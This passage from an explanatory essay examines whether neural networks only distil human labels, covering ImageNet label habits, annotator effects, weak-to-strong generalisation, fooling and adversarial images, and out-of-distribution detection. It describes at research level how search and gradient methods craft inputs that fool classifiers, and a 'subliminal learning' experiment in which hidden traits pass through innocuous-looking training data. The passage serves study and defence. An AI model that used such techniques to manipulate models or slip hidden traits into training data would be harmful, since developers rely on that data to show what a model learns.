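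Tsipras and colleagues also asked new annotators to name the main object in 10,000 ImageNet pictures. Of these, 2,156 contained objects from more than one class, and in 650 of those, most annotators chose a main object that didn't match the recorded label. Models still predicted the recorded label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, a picture labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, may mostly show a military uniform. Pickelhaube pictures often include uniforms, but uniform pictures less often include a pickelhaube, so a network can learn to answer "pickelhaube" when it detects both.

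The label is correct, since the helmet is in the picture, but the network has learned a habit of the labelling procedure. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) measured how much networks learn such habits. They collected new labels that allowed several correct answers per picture, then calculated how often a model would match the original label if it chose among the correct answers at random. The table compares this rate with those of VGG-16, an older network, and Noisy Student, one of the best at the time.

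| Class | Random choice among correct answers | VGG-16 | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 29.9% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Convertible | 73.0% | 78.6% | 97.6% |
| Cucumber | 74.2% | 70.5% | 93.2% |
| Swing | 87.5% | 72.0% | 100.0% |

Nearly every picture of a desktop computer also contains a monitor, and most contain a keyboard, so a score of 71% means the network has learned which of several correct answers ImageNet tends to record. Some of this could be sensible, because a picture found by searching for "desktop computer" may well have the computer in the middle, but that doesn't explain the 650 pictures in which most people thought something else was the main object.

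In the same study, the best networks were slightly more accurate than their labels. Judged by the new labels, the original ones were correct for 90.0% of pictures, the two best single models for about 90.5%, and a combination of three models for 91.2%. The comparison has some biases, though. The candidate labels shown to the new raters came from the models themselves, which may have helped the models. For animals, Beyer and colleagues counted the original label as an extra vote, which helped the original labels. The new labels are also open to dispute, since Kisel and colleagues found that studies relabelling the same pictures agreed on only somewhat more than half of them.

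A network can still copy ImageNet's habits and improve on its labels. The new labels accept any object that is in the picture, so a network isn't marked down for choosing the one ImageNet would have recorded. It does better than the original labels where they contained random mistakes that training averaged out.

Even stray mistakes can lower accuracy if training goes on long enough, because a network can memorise them one by one. When Beyer and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 900 passes through the data instead of 270, its accuracy on the new labels fell from 82.9% to 81.6%. They then used a stronger model to predict labels for pictures it hadn't trained on, and removed the roughly 10% of pictures where it disagreed with the recorded label. Trained on the remaining pictures, the ResNet-50 scored 83.7% after 270 passes and 83.3% after 900.

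### Learning the annotator

Mistakes are most likely to be shared when only a few people produce the data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets of questions and sentences written by paid workers. In one of them, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote more than 5,000 science questions, and one person wrote 24% of them. Giving a language model the identity of each question's writer raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. The model could also often identify the writer from the text alone, at least for the most prolific writers.

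In another test, Geva and colleagues kept all the questions by certain people out of the training data, then tested the model on them. Accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random selection of questions for all five groups of less prolific OpenBookQA authors, though the groups were small, so the individual figures are rough. Results for the most prolific authors were mixed, perhaps because some people write easier questions. To check this, the researchers moved between 10% and 30% of a prolific author's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the author's other questions rose by 10 to 20 points, which would be hard to explain if those questions were just difficult.

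The effect was much weaker in MNLI, a collection of about 400,000 sentence pairs by 380 people. These people wrote text as well as labelling it, so the models may have learned their phrasing more than their judgement. For instance, if someone tends to make the correct answer longer than the wrong ones, a model can use length as a shortcut even if every label is correct.

Hiring more annotators doesn't help if the question pushes them all in one direction. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments. One group judged only the facts, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, and the researchers recorded a violation if any forbidden feature was present. Another group saw the rule and judged whether the meal broke it. Logically, the two methods should agree, but the factual questions produced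 more violations, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing and comments.

Each item had 20 labels from each group, so a few careless annotators don't explain the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when they know they are judging whether someone broke a rule. Models trained on the factual answers reproduced the harsher standard. They were less accurate than models trained on direct judgements, by about as much as if 20% to 40% of the labels had random mistakes.

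A photograph of a tiger contains evidence about the animal, whatever an annotator wrote. But whether a borderline meal breaks a school's rule depends partly on how people apply the rule, so a network can't find the answer in the picture alone. It is therefore hard to say what correcting a label for such a meal would mean. The view that networks only distil human labels is closest to the truth for tasks like this one.

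### Models that outperform the people they imitate

A network that averages out its labellers' mistakes may end up better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave this a precise definition. Let R(f) be the average quality of the answers given by f, let f_1, …, f_k be the people who produced the training data, and let f̂ be the trained model. The model transcends its sources if

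R(f̂) > max_i R(f_i)

They prove that a model that imitates people perfectly can't outperform the best of them if everyone contributes equally to every kind of input. The ideal model's probabilities are then the average of those people's probabilities, so the quality of its answers is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best person's score. To do better, the model has to concentrate on its most probable answers, which it can do by sampling at a low temperature. A low temperature sharpens the probabilities, whereas the high temperature that Hinton and colleagues used in distillation flattens them.

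Suppose that in some chess position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six worse moves, each 10% of the time. A perfect imitator that chooses moves with the same probabilities also finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always plays its most probable move finds it every time. If the players instead choose the same losing move 50% of the time, always playing the most probable move means losing every time. A classifier that gives its most probable label similarly repeats the most common human answer, right or wrong, even when that answer is only slightly more common than the others.

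Zhang and colleagues trained language models on the written moves of online chess games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this unevenness if weak players mostly lose through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

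A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not exceed them. Zhang and colleagues think that weak players resemble better players who make random mistakes, while players rated 1,500 have more weaknesses in common. In positions common enough to compare, the moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. Three models are too few to confirm the explanation, but it fits the results with wrong labels. The researchers also say that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

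*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform its sources: denoising, selection and generalisation. The team tested each with simulated experts who wrote short texts about a fictional world, which let the researchers control exactly what each expert knew.

Denoising is the averaging described above. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A small language model trained on the texts of 100 such experts completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. This worked because about 20 experts agreed on each true fact, while the others mostly gave different wrong answers. When the model sampled at the ordinary temperature, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

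Selection can work even when most people share a misconception, as long as those who know better write more about the subject. For example, a lawyer might be right about 90% of legal questions and 10% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer might have the opposite scores. Each is right half the time overall. If the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text and the cryptographer writes 90% of the text on cryptography, a model that imitates the mixture is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time on both subjects, even without a low temperature. In the experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but a model could learn nearly all of them from enough experts who mostly wrote about what they knew.

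In generalisation, no expert knows the answer. One might know a person's employer and another the city that employer is in, so working out which city the person works in takes both facts. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the separate facts and on combined questions that a single expert could answer. On questions that needed two experts, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Rephrasing the training texts in many ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it to over 60%.

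Denoising and selection are compatible with a weaker version of the label view, in which networks distil the combined human record. Somebody had already supplied each correct answer, though no single person knew as much as the model. Generalisation is harder to reconcile with this view because the model answered questions that none of its sources could have answered, although its scores were modest. Writing out the intermediate fact makes the task easier because each step is then something that one of the experts knew.

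### Students that outperform their supervisors

Burns and colleagues studied what happens when the labeller is much less capable than the network it trains. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and used these imperfect labels to train a much larger model. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. Their main measure is the share of the gap that the student closes:

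performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that merely copies its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would with correct labels scores 1.

One of the smaller experiments by Burns and colleagues bears most directly on the label view. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that gets 56.6% of ImageNet pictures right. The student was DINO, a vision model trained on unlabelled pictures. The researchers froze DINO's representation and trained only a final layer, using 40,000 pictures labelled by AlexNet. The larger of two DINO versions scored 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when its final layer learned from correct labels. It therefore closed about 42% of the gap between AlexNet's score and the score with correct labels (7.6 of 18.3 points).

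More than 40% of AlexNet's answers were wrong, and some of its mistakes must have been consistent, so simple averaging can't be the whole explanation. Whether a mistake looks random depends partly on the student. AlexNet might confuse two animals because of a texture that hardly affects DINO's representation. DINO's final layer then can't predict when AlexNet will make the mistake, so the mistake cancels out as a random one would. The student can correct its supervisor because its representation makes the right grouping easier to learn than the supervisor's wrong one. DINO learned that representation from unlabelled pictures, which is good evidence for the representation view.

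The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, and the results depended on the task. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When predicting which chatbot answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%. Results on chess puzzles fell in between, with almost no gain when the supervisor was very weak.

These students had pretrained on a great deal of human text, which probably contained answers to similar questions. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and ran the DINO experiment partly to avoid the problem. The labels in the language experiments may therefore have done little more than determine which of its existing abilities the student used. This result is still evidence against the idea that a network gets its answers from its labels, though a defender of that idea could reply that the network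 got them from other people's writing.

Training for longer tends to make students worse, because the loss rewards them for matching the supervisor. With unlimited data, a student would copy every mistake it could represent and recover none of the gap. On the chatbot task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Random mistakes, by contrast, become easier to average out with more data.

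Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by changing the loss. They added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When student and supervisor were similar in size, it helped less and could make results worse. The method relies on the student's own answers being better than the labels, which would not be true of a network that had learned only the labels.

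Theory supports some of this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) bounds the student's errors and concludes that they depend mainly on the supervisor's quality and the training objective. It also warns against training the student for too long. For tasks with numerical answers, it proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's advantage is at least as large as its disagreement with the supervisor. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) separates the student's gains into correcting wrong labels and extending its knowledge to inputs that the supervisor's labels covered poorly.

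It is less clear that networks would correct human mistakes as easily. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes, but those supervisors were small language models, and a large model's training does little to teach it their mistakes. Human misconceptions, however, appear many times in the writing that models are trained on, so a model may predict them very well. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case of easily predicted mistakes by adding the supervisor's answer to the question, so that copying it required no skill. The share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to almost zero. A strong model could therefore be better at correcting a weak model's mistakes than people's, even if the people made fewer.

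### Information beyond the stated answer

Disagreement between labellers can show which pictures are ambiguous, but averaging treats it all as noise. Keeping only the majority answer removes this evidence along with the mistakes. Peterson and colleagues instead trained networks on the full spread of human votes, so the networks could learn from the disagreement.

Networks trained with only one label per picture can still partly learn which other classes fit a picture. Beyer and colleagues checked the second and third most probable answers of such classifiers. These were correct much less often than the first answers, but far more often than chance.

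In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case, which they called subliminal learning. In the experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a language model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They train another model on these numbers, which contain no reference to cats. Afterwards, the second model sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, and even gives answers such as "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several models, including GPT-4o and a small open model.

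The later paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that restricts how training can change each layer's parameters. If that is right, subliminal learning may be much less general than it first appeared. But it is still a case of one network passing on something that a person reading the training data would not notice, like the student that learned about 3s from a teacher's answers on other digits. Checking each number for mistakes would not have removed the preference for cats, because none of the numbers was a mistake.

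## Why classifiers confidently name objects in noise, and what that shows

The best-known example used to support the label view is a classifier that names an animal with near-certainty when shown television static. It comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015), whose abstract mentions a network "labeling with certainty that white noise static is a lion". The researchers had to search for such images, which retellings tend to leave out. On ImageNet, they found static that the network labelled with near-certainty for only 45 of the 1,000 classes.

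### Breeding images for a classifier

Nguyen and colleagues used two classifiers, LeNet and a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. LeNet is a small network that reads handwritten digits with an error rate below 1%. They generated images for these classifiers with an evolutionary algorithm, which searches by random variation and selection.

For each class, the program kept the image that had so far received the highest probability for that class. It repeatedly picked one of these images at random, altered it at random and ran the result through the classifier. If the altered image received a higher probability for any class than that class's current image, the program replaced the current image with it, without any person taking part in the selection.

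The researchers encoded the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel value was a separate number. These images started as random noise and still looked like static at the end. In the indirect encoding, a small network drew the image from the positions of its pixels, as on Picbreeder. Changing one weight could alter the whole picture, so these images had symmetries and repeated patterns. Picbreeder's users had bred recognisable objects this way, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their search would too. It mostly produced fooling images, which people can't recognise but a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence.

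| Classifier | Kind of image | Generations of search | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

In fewer than 50 generations, every run produced static images that the digit classifier identified as each of the digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The ImageNet classifier was much harder to fool with static, but it was about as confident in the patterned images as in photographs it got right. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives its median confidence on real photographs as 60% overall and 87% for those it classified correctly.

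The low figure for static is partly due to a weak search method. Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which calculates how to change each pixel to raise the probability of a chosen class. With this method, the ImageNet classifier's confidence reached 99.99% on images that were still mostly unrecognisable. Nonsense images that the classifier labels with near certainty are therefore easy to compute, but randomly generated static is very unlikely to produce one.

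The patterned images also contained some features of the objects the classifier named. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" had orange on blue, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated one such feature. When the researchers removed some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly, even though a real object wouldn't have so many. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the network had learned small and medium-sized features better than the overall structure of objects.

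Several networks shared some of these features. When two ImageNet classifiers differed only in their random starting weights, about 64% of the patterned images bred for one received the same top answer from the other. Between two different designs, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the figure was about 20%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Even when the answers of three networks were averaged, the search still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

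### Training a classifier to reject fooling images

Labelling some of these images and adding them to the training data did not stop new ones from fooling the digit classifier. Nguyen and colleagues gave the classifier an eleventh class for fooling images, retrained it with 6,000 examples, and evolved new images to fool the retrained network. They added 1,000 of the new images and repeated the process, for 15 rounds in all. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. New images in the last round still fooled the network with a median confidence of 99.15%, and the median never fell below 72% in any round.

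Retraining worked better on ImageNet. After Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 patterned images as an extra class, the median confidence that a new search reached fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retraining worked only because the extra class had about seven times as many images as an ordinary one. The researchers suspect that patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

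The retrained ImageNet network put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder in the new class. It had therefore learned to detect the style of the program that drew the pictures, whether or not they showed a recognisable object. This is a shortcut in the earlier sense, because the network learned a different rule from the one "unrecognisable image" would suggest to a person, even though every label in the new class was correct.

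### Forced choice and the size of the input space

An ordinary classifier has no "none of these" output, and softmax makes this worse because it depends only on the differences between logits. If a clear photograph gives "wolf" a logit of 12 and "husky" a logit of 8, the classifier's confidence in "wolf" is 98%. A meaningless image with logits of −10 and −14 gets the same 98%, although it provides much less evidence for either animal.

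The lead a logit needs for high confidence also depends on the number of classes. If all the other logits are equal, the top one needs a lead of about 6.8 for 99% confidence among ten classes, and about 11.5 among 1,000. This may be one reason the digit classifier was easier to fool. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a similar reason why ImageNet's many dog and cat breeds were unusually hard to imitate. An image that raises the logit for one spaniel probably raises the logits for other spaniels too. Their other explanation is that the network overfitted dogs and cats less because it had seen so many of them in training.

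They explain the high confidence mainly by the size of the input space. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible values per pixel, can take about 10^1,888 forms. LeNet trained on 60,000 of them. Training has to separate the real 3s from the real 8s, but each class also includes everything else on its side of the boundary. An image unlike any real 3 can therefore lie further from the boundary than the real 3s do, and the classifier then labels it a 3 with more confidence than it gives a real one.

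### Many small changes that add up

This doesn't explain how a search finds such images so quickly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that the cause is how close to linear most networks are. In the simplest case, a logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x. Suppose someone changes every pixel by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The logit becomes

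w·(x + ε sign(w)) = w·x + εmn

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.7% of the pixel range, the logit rises by 10.5. That is enough to turn an even choice between two classes into near-certainty, though no pixel has changed visibly.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has the same size, the typical effect of these changes grows with the square root of n, so in this example the logit would move by only about 0.03. This is why random static is usually harmless, while static shaped by a search isn't.

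Experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues support this account. When they changed handwritten digits in the calculated direction, a network misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on digits with random noise of the same strength hardly helped, leaving the error rate between 86% and 90%. Training on digits changed in the calculated direction lowered the error rate to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81%.

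The strict version of the explanation assumes that an ordinary image and its altered copy lie in a single region of inputs where the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the two lie in different regions. A path in the calculated direction also crossed more boundaries between regions than a path in a random direction. Small changes may still add up, because a function with many small bends can rise fairly steadily, but networks are less linear in these directions than the original argument assumed.

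### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common kind of network must give one class a probability close to 1 on some inputs. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. A network built from ReLUs divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

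Now take almost any image and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α. The scaled image moves along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and come back to it, so after a limited number of crossings the line stays in one region for good. In that region, the logit of class k is

z_k = αs_k + a_k

where s_k and a_k are constants. The class with the largest s pulls further and further ahead of the rest, and softmax turns its growing lead into a confidence that approaches 1. If two classes have slopes of 0.2 and 0.1 and equal constants, the confidence is 73% at α = 10, 99.3% at α = 50 and 99.995% at α = 100. The only condition is that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

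The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and the scaling soon exceeds it. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, then clipped the values back to the normal range. On all four datasets, the networks were still more than 95% confident about more than 98% of the clipped images. Goodfellow and colleagues earlier found a digit network that mistook 98% of Gaussian noise images for digits, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Gaussian noise has no maximum value, so their test is probably closer to the theorem's case than to ordinary static.

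Radial basis function networks don't behave this way. They compare an input with stored points, and each comparison contributes less the further away the input is. Hein and colleagues prove that far from all the stored points, such a network gives every class nearly the same probability, which is about 10% each with ten classes. It can learn from the same labels with the same cross-entropy loss, so the labels can't be what makes a ReLU network certain. Goodfellow and colleagues also found radial basis function networks harder to fool. They think researchers face a trade-off between making networks hard to fool and making them easy to train, because networks that are close to linear are easier to train.

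### Ordinary noise and searched noise

Hein and colleagues also measured average confidence on smoothed random noise, and then on the same noise after a search had changed each pixel by up to 30% of its range. The last column is for networks they trained with an extra loss term that penalised confidence on noise.

| Training data | Real test images | Noise | Noise after search | Noise after search, with extra training |
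|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (10 classes) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% | 16.2% |
| House numbers (10 classes) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% | 1.3% |

Ordinary noise always received less confidence than real images, which fits the drift towards the average label that Kang and colleagues found. But the drift can stop far short of that average, which for a ten-class network would mean a confidence of about 10%. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise was still 82.5%.

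Noise found by search does not follow this pattern. Kang and colleagues attribute the drift towards the average output to weak activity in the later layers, but when they tested adversarially altered digits, activity was stronger than normal in every layer. Their explanation is that the search aligns an input with the network's weights, which pushes the output away from the average.

Kang and colleagues also found an exception that involved no search. When they blurred photographs, a network that estimated people's ages drifted towards the average, but when they added random specks, it predicted higher ages. They suspect that the network had learned to use uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise was informative to the network because it contained a feature that had been useful in training.

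### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The simplest way to detect an unfamiliar input is to reject any image on which the classifier's confidence is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed in 2016 that this works surprisingly well, according to Kang and colleagues. Given a random CIFAR-10 test image and a random house number, Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is more confident about the CIFAR-10 image 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images would also accept 78% of the house numbers. On searched noise, the method does worse than guessing, because the network was more confident about the noise than about the real image about 96% of the time.

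The extra training in the last column of the table was much more effective. Adding plain noise to the training data, and rewarding the network for giving every class the same probability on it, brought confidence on such noise down to the minimum. On three of the four datasets, however, a search starting from noise could still push it above 94%. Hein and colleagues therefore trained the networks on the worst image that a search could find near each noise image:

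total loss = cross-entropy on labelled images + λ · E[max log-confidence near a noise image]

Training on noise with the new loss barely changed accuracy on real images. The CIFAR-10 network's error rate was 8.4%, compared with 8.9% after ordinary training. Its average confidence on house numbers, which it had never trained on, dropped from 80% to 26%. But its confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like its training data.

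Kang and colleagues instead changed what the network had to predict, without using any unfamiliar images in training. Their network estimated the reward for each answer, which was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network that drifts towards these averages will therefore abstain, and theirs abstained more often as they added noise to the images. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data.

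Another idea is to use a generative model to estimate how probable the image is, and to distrust any answer about an improbable one. Nguyen and colleagues suggested this in 2015, when such models couldn't yet handle ImageNet. Hein and colleagues cite later studies in which generative models assigned high probability to images of a different kind from those they were trained on, so this method isn't reliable by itself.

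Many recent detectors use vision-language models, which learn to match images with text. Such a detector can compare an image with the names of many things outside the classifier's list and reject the image if one of those names fits better. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) examines how these detectors work and what they are sensitive to.

Chatbots that can read images answer in ordinary text, so unlike a classifier, they can reply that a picture shows only noise. But no amount of training can cover more than a tiny part of the space of possible images, and researchers are still studying how these chatbots behave on unfamiliar ones. *OODBench* (2026), for instance, introduces an automated way to select unfamiliar data for testing vision-language models. There is little direct evidence about how current chatbots answer images like the ones Nguyen and colleagues bred,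 so the 2015 results can't be assumed to apply to them.

### Whether people see what the classifier detects

If fooling images contain features of their classes, people might be able to guess the classifier's answers. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 of the patterned images, each with the classifier's label and another image's label. People picked the classifier's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also did better than chance with all 48 labels to choose from, and even with eight images of static.

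Zhou and Firestone suggest that people distinguish between what something looks like and what it looks to be. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. A classifier can't express this difference, because it has to pick the best label on its list. On this account, "baseball" is a reasonable answer to red stitching on white, and the mistake is to read the classifier's output as a claim that the picture shows a baseball.

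Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found much weaker agreement between people and the classifier than they had reported. Zhou and Firestone had found that about 90% of people agreed with the classifier at above-chance rates when choosing from 48 labels. But a person needed only two matches in 48 images to count as above chance, and the same method would have given about 45% for blindfolded people. On average, people chose the classifier's label for only about 10% of the images, where guessing would give 2%. None of the 335 participants agreed with it on half the images or more. A few images accounted for much of the agreement, including one labelled "chain-link fence" that did look like a chain-link fence.

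Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments and found that people's agreement with the classifier depended heavily on which alternative labels they were offered. One image, which a classifier called a volcano, shows a glowing orange curve. "Volcano" is an easy choice if nothing about the other options is orange or curved, but a much harder one if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten such images, people agreed with the classifier 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were chosen at random, but only 28.5% of the time when they were similar-looking. Guessing would give 25%.

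The choice of alternative labels biases both figures. Random alternatives make the task too easy, while Dujmović and colleagues hand-picked similar ones to make it hard. Still, the classifier had labelled these images with more than 99% confidence when all 1,000 labels were available, including the similar ones. People can see that an image is orange and curved, but that isn't enough for them to settle on the label "volcano".

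The agreement between people and networks disappeared for images of static. Dujmović and colleagues used gradients to make new images of static that ImageNet classifiers named confidently, and people matched them to their classes no better than chance. People also did no better than chance with the static that Nguyen and colleagues had bred for the digit classifier. In another experiment, which used patterned images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike, people rarely agreed with the networks and agreed more often with one another.

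This is hard to explain on the label view. If a classifier only passed on people's judgements, people should recognise its confident answers as their own. They partly do for some of the patterned images, but with the static, the classifier must be responding to something that no annotator used.

### Real patterns, chance and artefacts

It is unclear what the network responds to in such images. Ilyas and colleagues showed that faint patterns people can't see help predict the class of ordinary photographs, so some of the answers could rest on real regularities. Others could result from accidents of one network's weights.

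Some evidence suggests that people are slightly sensitive to the same patterns. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two copies of one photograph, each altered very slightly to push classifiers towards a different class. People might be asked, for example, which of two copies of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat, with no time limit. Even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, on 52% of trials they picked the copy that the classifiers would pick, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the images.

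The effect was only two percentage points, but it was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the change. This makes it unlikely that all such patterns are peculiar to artificial networks. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistics of natural images, but the gap between 52% and 85% shows how differently the two use those statistics.

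According to an argument from the philosophy of science, some of these features could be artefacts, which fall between real patterns and chance. An artefact is a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the thing it measures. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn still produces the same pitch. The drop can mislead listeners about the horn, but anyone who understands the effect could use it to calculate the train's speed.

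A closer analogy to networks comes from mathematics, where engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't remove it. The overshoot helps locate the jump, but it is a poor estimate of the signal's value there. Similarly, a feature inside a classifier could predict the class well on ordinary photographs but be badly misleading on static.

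To tell artefacts from patterns in the data, researchers can compare networks of very different designs, much as sociologists check a finding with several instruments. A feature that appears across designs is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. The results of Nguyen and colleagues are mixed. Shared answers dropped from 64% to about 20% between designs, which suggests that much of what fools a network depends on its design. The remaining 20% is too high to be chance, but both designs had trained on ImageNet, so they could have learned the same quirks of that collection.

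### From fooling images to the label view

Fooling images are good evidence that training leaves a classifier's answers unconstrained over most of the space of possible inputs. The digit results show this especially clearly, since images could still fool the network after 15 rounds of new examples. But fooling images support the label view only if the network gives these confident answers because it contains nothing except its labels, and several of the experiments are evidence against that.

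The extra training on noise provides the most telling evidence. It reduced the confidence of Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks on searched noise from complete certainty to about 11%, while their accuracy on photographs stayed almost the same. Learning a rule about noise was enough, whereas the networks should have needed better knowledge of animals and vehicles if their certainty came from knowing nothing about these classes beyond their labels. A network's knowledge of its classes can therefore vary separately from its behaviour on nonsense, and testing one reveals little about the other.

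The labels on photographs don't indicate which images a classifier should refuse to name, so engineers have to supply that information through the data, the loss or the architecture. Defenders of the label view can rightly say that the rule about noise was a human judgement, and that the network would never have arrived at it alone. But engineers would still have to supply it if every label came from a DNA test, so this isn't a consequence of learning from people.

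The network's high confidence also fits poorly with the view that it only distils human labels. A network that relied on the labels alone would give every image the same low-confidence answer, the average of the training labels. To be classified with 99.99% confidence, an image has to activate features that the network learned from the pixels of its training images, such as the red stitching of a baseball. Searches for unrecognisable images that do this succeed because the network has such features and its training never required them to appear together in a recognisable object.

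## Whether generalisation improves with broader data and without human labels

Fooling images come from a deliberate search, so they are little evidence of how classifiers handle unfamiliar inputs in ordinary use, such as photographs from another country or a new camera. Researchers call a change to such inputs a natural distribution shift. They have trained classifiers on the same pictures with a different kind of target, and on different pictures with the same kind of label. If classifiers perform badly under these shifts because people labelled their training data, the first change should affect their performance and the second should make little difference.

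### A second test set for ImageNet

A classifier can be less accurate on a new test set even when that set closely copies the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from Flickr, as the original had, uploaded around the same time as the original pictures, and gave crowdworkers much the same instructions for choosing those that matched each class. The classifiers they tested typically lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%.

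One possible cause was that years of tuning had fitted classifiers to quirks of the original test pictures. In that case the newest classifiers, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less. The results lay close to a straight line, with accuracy in per cent:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test set therefore corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

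The choice of pictures mattered much more. For each picture, Recht and colleagues recorded the selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who agreed that it matched its class. They then drew three test sets from the same pool.

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
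| Only pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. The classifiers did best on the pictures that people agreed about most. But people probably agree most about pictures that show the object large and in a normal pose, so we can't tell from this result whether the higher accuracy reflects human agreement, as the label view might suggest, or clear photography.

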